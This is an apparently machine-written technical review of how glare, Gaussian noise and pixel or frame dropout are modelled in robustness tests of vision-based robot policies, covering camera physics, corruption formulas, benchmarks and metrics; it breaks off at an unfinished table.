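# Light patches, Gaussian noise and sensor dropout as tests of robot vision

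## How a robot acts on camera images, and how its vision is tested

A vision-based embodied agent is a robot, vehicle or simulated body that chooses its actions from camera images. Household robots, self-driving cars and robotic arms can all work this way, and in many recent systems a single neural network converts pixels into movement. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. Policies learn mostly from clean images, but cameras outside the laboratory face glare, darkness and broken electronics. Researchers therefore damage the images in controlled ways and record what the machine does.

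These tests are grouped into perturbation families. Each family is a set of image changes produced by one formula with adjustable strength, called severity. A light patch is extra light on part of the image, from glare, a lamp, a laser or a projector; related tests change the lighting of the whole scene. Gaussian noise imitates electronic noise by adding an independent random number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) to every pixel value. Sensor dropout is the loss of pixels, lines, frames or a whole camera. Published scores for the three families are hard to compare because the tests also differ in severity and in whether someone searched for the worst case.

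### From light to motor command

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong in each component of a vehicle camera. Light first passes through the lens, where reflections of the sun or a lamp off the glass elements can cause glare, which leaves coloured spots in a line in the picture. A faulty shutter or iris also acts at this stage by letting in the wrong amount of light, which in extreme cases makes the image entirely black or entirely white.

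The image sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of light receivers, called photosites, that register only brightness. A mosaic of colour filters, called the Bayer filter, covers them in repeating groups of two green, one red and one blue. Each photosite builds up an electrical charge in proportion to the light that hits it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. These steps introduce electronic noise, random fluctuations that affect the image most when there is little light to measure. Data can also be lost at the sensor. A dead photosite leaves a black dot, and other sensor faults leave bands across the picture. In a CCD sensor, one of the two common types, the circuitry reads out the charges row by row, so a single fault during readout can plausibly lose a whole line.

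The numbers then reach the image signal processor, a chip that fills in the two missing colours at every pixel, reduces noise, and sharpens and compresses the image. Ceccarelli and Secci list noise as a fault of this chip, which makes sense because the chip normally removes part of the noise that is always present. If the chip stops responding, the camera transmits nothing. Otherwise the finished image goes to the policy, and a controller converts the policy's output into motor commands.

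Simulated tests skip most of this chain. The simulator renders a finished image without any photosites, and the testers then corrupt it. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura et al., 2026) represents this step as $x' = C(x, M)$, where $x$ is the clean frame, $M$ the type of artifact and $C$ the process that applies it between camera and policy. Noise added at this point does not pass through a real camera's noise reduction. Lighting tests can make their change earlier, as in the indoor simulations of *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang et al., 2025), where the lamp itself changes and the renderer computes what the camera records.

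### The closed loop

Li and colleagues describe a robot's movement through a house with three relations. With the corruption $C$ inserted, they read

$$o_t = r(E, s_t, l_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid C(o_1), \dots, C(o_t), I), \qquad s_{t+1} = \Phi(s_t, a_t).$$

The renderer $r$ produces the observation $o_t$, an image, from the environment $E$, the robot's position and orientation $s_t$, and the lighting $l_t$. The policy $\pi$ takes the instruction $I$ and the images so far and returns a probability for each possible action, and the agent samples its action $a_t$ from these probabilities. The function $\Phi$ then moves the robot to its next state, which determines the next image. This cycle, in which each action affects the next image, is called the closed loop.

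A robot's mistakes change what its camera sees next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. After a wrong turn, the new view may let the policy steer back, or it may show a corner of the room unlike anything in the training data, where the policy does badly even on a clean image. Li and colleagues remark that a navigating agent can often correct early deviations, while late ones usually decide the outcome.

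Many policies take in earlier frames as well as the current one, because a single image rarely shows everything that matters about a scene. A corrupted frame can therefore keep affecting the robot's actions after the camera has recovered, and good frames from before a blackout may help the robot continue its task during it.

The effect of image damage also depends on whether it is attached to the camera or to the scene. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues point out that a spot on the lens stays in the same part of the image wherever the robot looks. A bright patch on a wall leaves the image when the robot turns away. For all these reasons, nobody can infer a robot's failure rate from the accuracy of its vision on single images.

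### Two kinds of agent

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Its builders usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, then train it further on recorded robot movements. RT-2, an early example, represented continuous motion as discrete text tokens, so the network could produce movements the way it produces words. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, does the same. Tokens tend to make motion less smooth and precise, and the later models π0 and SmolVLA use flow matching instead. The network starts with random numbers and shifts them step by step along a learned direction until they form a short sequence of continuous movements, called an action chunk. If the robot carries out the whole chunk before it takes in another image, one bad image affects every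 movement in the chunk. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models that generate actions in several different ways. Because the term VLA describes only a model's inputs and outputs, it gives little reason to expect two VLA models to fail alike.

SPOC (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is a navigation agent, a robot that moves through buildings. It has wheels, an arm and two colour cameras, one pointing in the direction of travel and the other at the arm, but no depth sensor or positioning system. At each step, a transformer (the network type behind language models) combines the written goal, the current images and the earlier images and actions, and picks one of 20 discrete actions, such as moving 20 cm, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or grasping. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths through about 200,000 computer-generated houses, with deliberately altered images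 mixed in. Vision is still its weak point, even on clean images. When Ehsani and colleagues supplied the true location of the target object, success at finding objects rose from 55% to 85%. FLaRe, a second agent in the lighting experiments, is SPOC after further training by trial and error.

### The simulated tasks

Most of the evidence from manipulation comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one skill after another. A robot arm places a bowl on a plate, opens a drawer or puts a named object into a basket. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the spatial arrangement, the object and the goal, respectively. The remaining hundred tasks mix these demands, and ten of them are long tasks that other papers call LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The simulator judges success by checking logical conditions such as "the bowl is on the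 plate", so no person has to.

Later work has added perturbations to the same tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) scores light and noise as separate categories, alongside changes of camera, robot, language, background and layout. LIBERO-MOR applies 22 perturbations at three severities each. Ten affect vision, including Gaussian noise, brightness, shadow and occlusion, but none switches a camera off.

Meta-World offers 50 table-top tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a door or a window or pushing a puck. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) gave their policies a list of 39 numbers, mostly positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and no images. Tests of VLA models on Meta-World therefore rely on rendered views that were not part of the original design. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues,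 2025) reports numerous undocumented changes between versions.

CHORES, which Ehsani and colleagues released with SPOC, tests navigation. Its tasks are to find an object, pick up an object in view, find an object and then pick it up (Fetch), and visit every room of a house. Li and colleagues use all of these except picking up an object in view.

### Fixed corruptions and optimised perturbations

A fixed corruption follows a rule chosen without regard to what harms the policy most. The rule may include chance. For example, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues draw black lines at random places over 20% or 50% of the image, which is still a fixed corruption because the placement doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour. An optimised perturbation is found by searching for a shape, position or timing that makes the policy fail.

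*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) represents a disturbed view as $V' = V + \delta$, a formula that can describe both random noise and deliberate attacks. The disturbance $\delta$ is Gaussian noise if it is drawn from a normal distribution, and an attack, perhaps one too faint for a person to notice, if it is computed to make the agent pick a wrong command. Light can also be random or optimised, and Li and colleagues compare a lamp of random brightness with a lamp whose brightness they searched for. Comparing an optimised light with random noise would change both the type of disturbance and whether it was optimised, so either could explain a higher failure rate under the light.

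Strictly, "adversarial" describes only optimised perturbations. Many papers use the word for any harsh visual condition, so it is worth checking whether the perturbations were found by a search. "Adversarial training" is also ambiguous. It usually means training a policy on perturbations optimised against it. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues instead use it for training an image-repair network, without attacking the robot policy. The network learns by competing with a second network that is trained to tell repaired images from clean ones.

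Searches also differ in how much access to the network they need. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, also distinguish digital attacks, which alter pixel values, from physical ones, which alter things in the world such as road signs or the beam of a flashlight.

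A black-box attack can still require a lot of information and control. In the indoor lighting study, Li and colleagues run an episode with the lamp slightly brighter and slightly darker, keep whichever setting drives the agent further off course, and repeat. For sudden switches, they simulate the next step with the lamp on and with it off before choosing. They don't use the network's internals, but they do need the agent's position and heading, the location of the goal, and the ability to rewind the environment, which an intruder in a real house would not have.

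### What the scores measure

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\text{successful episodes}}{\text{all episodes}}.$$

Chen and colleagues compare the rates with and without damage as a ratio, the relative robustness:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Studies of attacks tend to report the attack success rate, which Li and colleagues count only over episodes that succeed on clean images:

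$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{episodes that succeed clean and fail perturbed}}{\text{episodes that succeed clean}}.$$

Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 episodes on clean images and 60 of the same 100 under a perturbation. The drop is 30 percentage points. Relative robustness is 60/90, or 66.7%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues would report a change of −33.3%, because their Δ is relative to the clean rate, and a hurried reader could take that for percentage points. The attack success rate does not follow from the two totals, since some episodes that fail on clean images may succeed on damaged ones. Two cases show the range:

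| | No failures turn into successes | Ten failures turn into successes |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed clean and perturbed | 60 | 50 |
| Succeed clean, fail perturbed | 30 | 40 |
| Fail clean, succeed perturbed | 0 | 10 |
| Fail both | 10 | 0 |
| Relative robustness | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Attack success rate | 33.3% | 44.4% |

An attack success rate of 44% in one paper and a relative robustness of 67% in another may describe the same robot under the same damage.

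Chance can also push the attack success rate above zero. Policies such as SPOC sample their actions from a distribution, so two runs of the same episode can end differently. If a robot succeeded 90% of the time, independently in every run, 10% of the episodes that had succeeded would fail in a second clean run. A search that tried ten harmless settings and stopped at the first failure would find one in about 65% of those episodes, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Real failures cluster in hard episodes, which shrinks the effect, and an experimenter can remove it by fixing the random draws. Still, a fair baseline for an optimised perturbation gives random settings the same number of tries as the optimiser.

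The ratios are unreliable when the agent rarely succeeds. Ehsani and colleagues measured 14% success for SPOC on Fetch. At that rate, a test of 200 episodes has only about 28 successes in the denominator of the attack success rate, so each one changes the result by more than three percentage points.

None of these measures shows how the robot failed. Chen and colleagues end every episode after 220 steps, so an arm that pauses too long and an arm that knocks the bowl off the table both score zero. Li and colleagues also measure the average episode length, which at least shows whether the agent wandered.

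## How each perturbation models a camera fault

In the formulas below, $I$ is the clean image and $I'$ the damaged one. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. Most of the worked examples use one number per pixel, as in a grey picture. Each formula models only some features of a physical fault, so a policy may work under the simulated fault but fail under the real one, or vice versa.

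### Added light

The sun or a lamp can spoil an image without lighting up anything the robot needs to see. Besides causing flare, its light scatters off dust, scratches and grease on the lens and lays a pale haze over the whole picture. This light reaches the photosites together with the light from the scene, and a photosite registers only the sum. The physical formula is therefore an addition:

$$I' = \operatorname{clip}(I + L).$$

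Here $L$ is the light added at each pixel, and "clip" reduces any result above the maximum to the maximum. The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288 for measuring cameras gives the range of a $k$-bit camera as 0 to $2^k - 1$, which is 0 to 255 for eight bits (EMVA, 2021). The signal normally reaches this digital maximum before the photosite itself is full. A pixel at the maximum is saturated, and more light doesn't change its value.

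Take two neighbouring pixels on the edge of a bowl, with values of 100 and 160:

| Added light | Darker pixel | Brighter pixel | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 160 | 60 | 1.60 |
| 60 | 160 | 220 | 60 | 1.38 |
| 120 | 220 | 255 | 35 | 1.16 |
| 200 | 255 | 255 | 0 | 1.00 |

Weak glare doesn't change the difference between the two pixels, but it lowers their ratio, so the edge looks fainter. If $L$ is known, subtracting it restores the edge. Once both pixels saturate, no processing can recover the edge from that frame. Saturation also changes colours, because the strongest colour channel reaches its maximum first. For example, adding 80 units of white light turns an orange pixel of (220, 120, 40) into a much paler (255, 200, 120).

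Image software often combines pictures by a different rule, the blend:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha L.$$

The opacity $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Ceccarelli and Secci blend partly transparent pictures of ice, rain and condensation into their frames. A blend makes sense for ice, which blocks some of the light from the scene, but not for glare, which adds light without blocking any. If $L$ is pure white, a blend with $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the two bowl pixels into 177.5 and 207.5, and one with $\alpha = 0.9$ turns them into 239.5 and 245.5. The difference is always $(1-\alpha)$ times 60, so apart from rounding it disappears only at $\alpha = 1$, when nothing of the original picture remains. A blend can also darken a bright pixel, which added light can't do: with $L = 150$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a value of 230 falls to 190.

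The effect of a published severity weight depends on whether the light pattern is added to the image or blended with it. In *Phantom Menace*, a study of attacks on the cameras and microphones of VLA robots, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a camera attack with light as the sum of ambient and malicious light. To simulate a laser that blinds the camera, they shone a real laser into a camera, recorded the pattern and superimposed it on simulated images with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Their phrase "linearly superimpose" could describe either addition or blending. For a bowl pixel of 160 and a pattern value of 255, a weight of 0.5 gives 255 under addition and 207.5 under blending. Even at a weight of 0.9, blending keeps a tenth of the scene's contrast, whereas a laser that saturates the sensor leaves none. Another attack, which paints coloured stripes with a flickering laser, uses weights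 of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so 0.5 counts as weak for the stripes but medium for the blinding laser. The two higher stripe weights cannot be blending opacities, because an opacity cannot exceed 1.

A lamp or projector aimed at an object brightens pale surfaces more than dark ones, whereas haze from the lens adds the same amount to both. This is because every surface reflects a certain share of the light that falls on it. Suppose a black mug has a pixel value of 40 and the table under it 160. A lamp that doubles the illumination raises them to 80 and 320, so the table would still be four times as bright as the mug, but the camera clips its value to 255.

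Lu and colleagues recorded their projected patterns on a white background, which reflects nearly all the light. Adding that recording to an image of a black mug makes the mug brighter than the projector could. Simple addition is correct when the projector points straight into the lens, a variant they also describe. Li and colleagues' simulated lamps avoid the excess brightness because the renderer calculates what each surface reflects.

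Even adding the glare is exact only if pixel values are proportional to light, and those in a finished image are not. The image signal processor applies a tone curve that lifts dark areas, often close to raising each value (on the 0–1 scale) to the power 1/2.2. Under that curve, the bowl pixels of 100 and 160 represent 12.8% and 35.9% of the maximum light. Glare that adds another 20% of the maximum raises these to 32.8% and 55.9%, which the curve converts to pixel values of 154 and 196. The difference between the pixels shrinks from 60 to 42 without any saturation, a loss that a tester misses by adding a constant to the finished pixels.

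Many cameras also respond to a bright light by shortening the exposure, which gives

$$I' = \operatorname{clip}\big(g\,(I + L)\big), \qquad g < 1.$$

A real light patch can cause the camera to reduce its exposure, which darkens the rest of the image, including the object the robot is reaching for. If the exposure halves, pixels far from the glare with values of 100 and 160 drop to 50 and 80, on a scale proportional to light. The usual patch formula doesn't model this darkening because it changes only the pixels under the patch.

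Test suites usually treat overall brightness as a separate perturbation. Ceccarelli and Secci use ten brightness settings from 0 (black) to 15 (almost white), where 1 is the clean image. If the setting multiplies each pixel value, both bowl pixels already saturate at 3. *ROBUSTNAV*, a benchmark for navigation agents, simulates low light by converting each frame to hue, saturation and value (its brightness) and reducing the value. This makes the image darker but no noisier, whereas a real dark room produces a grainy image because the sensor catches few photons. A policy could pass this test by learning to brighten its input, which would not be enough in a real dark room.

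### Electronic noise

The usual formula for Gaussian noise, as Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, write it, is

$$I' = \operatorname{clip}(I + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where the deviation $\sigma$ of the random number $\varepsilon$ is the same for every pixel value. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.20 on the 0–1 scale, or 51 grey levels out of 255. In about a third of cases, a mid-grey pixel of 128 then ends up below 77 or above 179. Xie and colleagues use 0.2745, or 70 grey levels, when they compare their training method with others.

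Noise in a real camera depends on brightness because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. EMVA models the number of electrons these photons release in a photosite with a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. Its variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. This photon noise comes from light itself and is the same in every camera.

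The electronics add readout noise, which follows a normal distribution and doesn't depend on the brightness. Rounding to whole grey levels adds a little more. Independent variances add up, so with a gain of $K$ grey levels per electron the total variance of a pixel is

$$\sigma_y^2 = K\,(\mu_y - \mu_{\text{dark}}) + K^2\sigma_d^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average pixel value, $\mu_{\text{dark}}$ is its average with no light, and $\sigma_d$ is the readout noise in electrons. The variance is approximately $ax + b$, where $x is the brightness, the slope $a$ comes from the photons and the constant $b$ comes from the electronics. In *PoGaIN*, Bähler, El Helou and colleagues derive the same law in another notation. They draw a Poisson number with mean $ax$ and divide it by $a$, which gives a mean of $x$ and a variance of $ax/a^2 = x/a$. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation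 $b$ brings the variance to $x/a + b^2$. Their $a$ is the inverse of the slope, which is easy to miss when comparing fitted values from two papers.

To measure this line for a particular camera, engineers following the standard point it at an even light and take two pictures at the same exposure. Subtracting one picture from the other removes every difference between pixels that stays the same from frame to frame. The variance of what remains is twice the noise variance in one picture, because both pictures contributed noise. Repeating this at many brightness levels gives a line whose slope is the gain and whose intercept gives the readout noise. A robot's owner may have only ordinary pictures, but *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data* (Foi, Trimeche and colleagues, 2008) fits the two parameters to a single raw image. Its algorithm starts from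 patches that appear to have one underlying brightness and estimates the average and the spread in each.

How strong is a deviation of 0.20 by comparison? The signal-to-noise ratio is the average signal divided by its standard deviation. At mid-grey, the test noise gives $0.5/0.20 = 2.5$, or about 8 decibels ($20\log_{10} 2.5$). For comparison, take an illustrative sensor that saturates at 10,000 electrons and has a readout noise of 3 electrons. At half brightness it collects 5,000 electrons, and the ratio is

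$$\frac{5000}{\sqrt{5000 + 3^2}} \approx 71,$$

or 37 decibels. Its noise is 1.8 grey levels, one twenty-eighth of the test noise.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues describe their noise as typical of low light, high ISO settings (strong amplification) or thermal interference. Amplification alone can't produce it, because gain multiplies signal and noise equally and leaves their ratio unchanged except for rounding. For the ratio to fall to 8 decibels, the illustrative sensor would need so little light that it collected about 11 electrons at a mid-grey pixel instead of 5,000, a reduction by a factor of 444. With the same lens and exposure, that is the step from an office lit at 500 lux to about 1 lux, darker than most lit streets. Heat is an even less likely cause at video rates. Thermal electrons accumulate with exposure time, and even at 100 per second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second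 collects only about three. A deviation of 0.20 best represents a picture taken in near darkness, amplified to normal brightness and sent on without noise reduction.

The next table gives the standard deviation of the noise, in grey levels, at four pixel values, before clipping and rounding. "Speckle" is noise proportional to the pixel value, $I' = I + I \odot \varepsilon$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *ROBUSTNAV* and Xie and colleagues both include it. Its strength here is set to match the Gaussian noise at mid-grey.

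| Pixel value | 0 | 32 | 128 | 227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative sensor in good light | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Same sensor in near darkness, amplified | 34 | 39 | 51 | 61 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.20$ | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Speckle, $\sigma = 0.40$ | 0 | 13 | 51 | 91 |

When the light increases fourfold, photon noise doubles, constant noise stays the same, and speckle quadruples. Constant noise is therefore too strong in the shadows and too weak in the highlights, while speckle is too weak in the shadows and too strong in the highlights. In near darkness, constant noise is a tolerable approximation because readout noise makes up much of the total. In good light, it fails to vary with brightness as real noise does, but the real noise there is so weak that the difference hardly matters.

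A published $\sigma$ is also hard to interpret without its pixel scale. Ceccarelli and Secci list deviations from 0.2 to 5 and describe the lowest as very low noise and the highest as excessive. On a 0–1 scale, 0.2 is not very low, since it is the setting just compared with near darkness. If the scale is 0–255, the supposedly excessive 5 is a mild grain of 2%. Neither scale fits both descriptions, so anyone reproducing the test has to check the code.

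Clipping also shifts the average brightness of noisy pixels. Half of the random numbers added to a black pixel are negative, and clipping turns those results back into 0, so the average rises from 0 to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 20 grey levels for $\sigma = 0.20$. White pixels drop by the same amount on average. Strong Gaussian noise therefore washes out the image a little as well as making it grainy. Because of a similar effect, the straight-line law for real raw data holds only for a certain range of values above zero.

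Processing in the camera after the sensor changes the noise again. EMVA requires noise to be independent from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame, and lists colour interpolation, denoising and edge sharpening as steps that break this condition. A camera that uses such steps falls outside the standard's simple linear procedure. Jaehne, in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, notes that the simple model is inadequate for a growing number of cameras, and the standard's 2021 release added a more general procedure for them.

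Colour interpolation correlates the errors of neighbouring pixels. If one red photosite reads 10 levels too high, the pixels around it take on part of the error when the processor fills in their missing red values, producing a soft blotch instead of a single wrong dot. Averaging reduces blotches less than dots. For example, shrinking an image by averaging blocks of four pixels cuts independent noise of 51 levels to about 26, but only to about 40 if the errors of each pair of pixels in the block have a correlation of 0.5. The independent noise in a test may therefore be stronger than a real camera's but easier to remove by averaging.

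Real sensors also have a pattern that does not change between frames, because each pixel has its own offset and sensitivity, and whole rows or columns can deviate together. EMVA objects to the common name "fixed pattern noise" for this, since noise varies in time and the pattern doesn't. Drawing $\varepsilon$ afresh for every frame imitates noise, while drawing it once per episode imitates a fixed pattern, which moves with the camera like dirt on the lens. Xie and colleagues put visual noise that varies from frame to frame in a separate category, called dynamic artifacts, and use it only for evaluation.

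Glare also increases noise, an effect that neither formula captures alone. Suppose two areas of the scene produce 2,000 and 3,000 electrons and haze adds 5,000 to each. The added photons raise the noise in the darker area from 45 to 84 electrons, so the 1,000-electron difference between the areas falls from 22 times the noise to 12 times. This happens even though nothing saturates and a program could subtract the haze. Light added to a finished image in software doesn't bring this extra noise.

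### Missing pixels

For lost data, testers multiply the image by a mask:

$$I' = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot c.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the data survive and 0 where they are lost, and $c$ is the value that fills the gap, usually 0 for black. The formula can model a dead pixel, a lost line or a black frame, depending on where the mask is 0. Ceccarelli and Secci set 1, 50, 200 or 500 scattered pixels to black, or draw one or three black lines. Xie and colleagues erase a randomly placed square and fill it with a constant in one test and with random values in another.

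Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues black out a square in the centre of the image and call this a catastrophic sensor failure. A square hole in an otherwise intact picture looks more like a sticker on the lens than anything a sensor's readout would produce. They chose the centre because the objects in most manipulation tasks appear there. They did not search for the most harmful position, so the square still counts as a fixed corruption, though it is a borderline case.

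A real dead photosite looks different from a black pixel, because it measures only one colour. Suppose a red photosite in an evenly grey area of value 120 stops working. Simple colour interpolation fills in missing red values by averaging the nearest red photosites. The red values in the finished image around the dead photosite are then

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 90 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 90 | 60 | 90 |

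while green and blue stay at 120 throughout. The result is a small cyan blot, three pixels wide, with no fully black pixel in it.

Most cameras would remove the blot before anyone saw it. Ceccarelli and Secci cite methods that detect dead pixels inside the device and circuits that correct them on a single chip. A typical correction compares a photosite with its nearest neighbours of the same colour. If they read 118, 121, 119 and 122 and the photosite reads 0, the processor replaces the 0 with their average, 120. The maker can also store a list of bad photosites at the factory, which makes detection unnecessary. The replacement is nearly perfect on an even surface but can be far off at an edge. If two neighbours read 40 and two read 200, the average is 120, but the true value was probably close to 40 or 200. In a cluster of dead photosites, the method has few working neighbours to average.

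Shrinking the image hides isolated defects even if the camera doesn't correct them. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues use frames of 360 by 360 pixels in LIBERO. If a camera with about two million photosites produced such a frame, each pixel would average 16 photosites, and one dead photosite would lower a pixel's value from 120 to 112.5. All 16 would have to fail to make the pixel black. A few hundred black pixels in a frame this small would therefore require thousands of dead photosites, grouped in clusters of 16.

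Pixels can also be partly faulty, not just dead or working. EMVA sets no limit beyond which a pixel counts as defective, because some applications tolerate outliers and others don't. It asks for a histogram of the deviations instead. A more faithful formula would give each pixel $i$ its own sensitivity $g_i$ and offset $d_i$, so that $I'_i = g_i I_i + d_i$. A dead pixel has $g_i = 0$ and $d_i = 0$, while a pixel stuck at white has $g_i = 0$ and $d_i = 255$. Most other pixels have $g_i$ close to 1 and $d_i$ close to 0.

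Salt-and-pepper noise sets each pixel to black or white with probability $p$. When the positions are redrawn in every frame, it is a better model of scattered errors in data transmission than of dead pixels, although people sometimes take it for a simulation of dead pixels. A single frame may look similar, but dead pixels stay in place and the noise does not. With $p = 0.05$, a frame of 360 by 360 pixels has about 6,480 wrong pixels. Only about 324 of them are also wrong in the next frame, since the chance of hitting the same pixel twice is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. A policy with a memory, or simple averaging software, can therefore repair each frame using the previous one. With dead pixels, a stationary robot never receives the missing values, but if the camera moves, other photosites capture those points of the scene.

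### Missing lines

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues attribute their random black lines to interlaced video, rolling shutters or electromagnetic interference. These causes produce different patterns. Interlaced video sends the odd and even lines of a picture in turn. If one set went missing, every second line would be lost, and each lost line would have an intact line above and below it. Blacking out a random 50% of the lines is harsher, because a lost line would also lose both its neighbours in a quarter of cases if the lines are one pixel high and independent.

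A rolling shutter exposes the rows of an image one after another. This slants moving objects but does not blacken any part of the image by itself. A flickering light can produce stripes, however, because it is on while some rows are exposed and off during others. Lu and colleagues use a rapidly switched laser to simulate an attack based on this effect. The stripes resemble those of a transmission fault, but they consist of added light, and the scene still contributes to them where the pixels are not saturated.

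Cable interference comes closest to causing true line loss, but even then the lost lines may not be black. Lu and colleagues describe how this happens with MIPI CSI-2, a common camera interface. The camera sends raw data line by line, before colour interpolation, and the system discards lines with transmission errors. The missing lines disrupt the colour decoding of the lines that follow.

A missing row of raw data can turn a green object purple. The raw rows alternate between blue–green and green–red, and a green object might give 20 for blue, 200 for green and 20 for red. If one blue–green row is lost, the next green–red row takes its place, and the decoder reads the 200 as blue and the 20 as green. One row later, it reads 20 as green and 200 as red. The object's colour becomes (200, 20, 200), a strong purple, and stays that way until another lost row restores the alternation. Lu and colleagues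 paint 8, 12 or 16 purple stripes into their images for this reason. The mask formula with black filling omits both the false colour and the upward shift of everything below a lost line.

Interference can also corrupt the memory addresses at which the receiver stores the picture. Parts of two frames then end up in one image, which the mask formula describes if the filling $c$ is another frame instead of a constant:

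$$I'_t = M \odot I_t + (1 - M) \odot I_{t'}.$$

Lu and colleagues use truncation ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for this fault. Individual pixels look undamaged, but an arm may appear in two places at once, or its upper half may not connect with its lower half.

### Black, missing and frozen frames

If the mask is zero everywhere, the policy receives a uniform image, $I' = c$. Testers use black frames to represent a dead camera, although a dead camera sends no image. The software between the camera and the policy may then stop the robot, pass on a black image or repeat the last good one. Ceccarelli and Secci left out faults that yield no image when they tested object detectors, and in their driving simulation they used black images as the extreme case of a brightness fault.

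The pixel value used to fill in for a missing camera image can affect the result. Many networks first shift and rescale their input, for example from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. A black frame then becomes −1 at every pixel, which is one end of the range, while mid-grey becomes 0. Such a network therefore receives a strong and unusual input from a black frame, rather than no input. Results for black frames may not hold for grey ones, or for a policy that receives an explicit signal when a camera is missing.

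A frozen frame repeats an old image:

$$I'_t = I_{t_0} \quad \text{for } t \geq t_0.$$

Ceccarelli and Secci mention one possible cause of a frozen image, a failed correction of lens distortion that leaves the image stuck at that stage of processing. If a pixel shows the dark gripper at a value of 60 when the image freezes, it stays at 60 even after the arm moves on and the pixel should show the table at 180. Ceccarelli and Secci point out that software can easily detect entirely black or white images, but every pixel in a frozen image has a plausible value, so only a comparison over time exposes the fault. The comparison is simple on a real camera because noise makes frames differ slightly even when nothing moves, so two identical raw frames in a row are suspicious. A simulator without noise also produces identical frames when the scene is motionless, so a detector that looks for them would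 have to be tested on real images.

### Physical properties compared

Faults with similar formulas can behave differently as the robot moves. The table sorts the faults by whether they stay fixed to the scene or to the camera, whether they change over time, and whether the information in the affected pixels is hidden or destroyed. "Hidden" means that a pixel's value still depends on the current scene but is mixed with something else. "Destroyed" means that the value no longer depends on the current scene, although another frame or camera may still show the same spot.

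| Fault or perturbation | Fixed to | Over time | Information in the affected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp or projected spot on a surface | Scene | Constant if the light is steady | Hidden; destroyed where saturated |
| Flare and haze in the lens | Neither; depends on the angle between light and lens | Changes as the robot moves | Hidden; destroyed where saturated |
| Laser that blinds the camera | Neither; depends on the beam and the lens | Constant or flickering | Destroyed |
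| Photon and readout noise | Camera | New in every frame | Hidden |
| Added Gaussian noise | Camera | New in every frame if redrawn | Hidden; destroyed where clipped |
| Dead pixel | Camera | Constant | Destroyed |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Camera | New positions in every frame if redrawn | Destroyed |
| Lost lines | Camera | Constant for a broken row, changing under interference | Destroyed |
| Black frame or dead camera | Camera | Constant until the camera recovers | Destroyed everywhere |
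| Frozen frame | An earlier view | Constant while the scene changes | Destroyed everywhere, with an old view in its place |

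## What theory predicts about the three families

Comparing a noisy image with one that has a hole in it requires a common measure of how much each image has changed. When the changes are the same size, a simple model of a network gives some idea of which kind of damage should matter more, and how much a deliberate search for harmful changes can increase the effect.

### Three measures of size

Let $\delta = I' - I$ be the change to an image with $d$ values, each between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, has $d = 150{,}528$. Researchers usually measure $\delta$ in one of three ways:

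$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of changed values}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

These are the L0, L∞ and L2 sizes. L2 is the square root of the total squared change, and engineers call that total the energy of the change.

Gaussian noise with a deviation of 0.20 has an average squared change of $0.20^2 = 0.04$ per value, if clipping is ignored. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, turning a value black changes it by $x$, and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3. Saturating a value changes it by $1-x$, which also has an average square of 1/3. Since $0.04 / (1/3) = 0.12$, the noise has the same energy as blacking out, or saturating, 12% of the frame. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of other perturbations:

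| Perturbation | Share of values changed | Largest change | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
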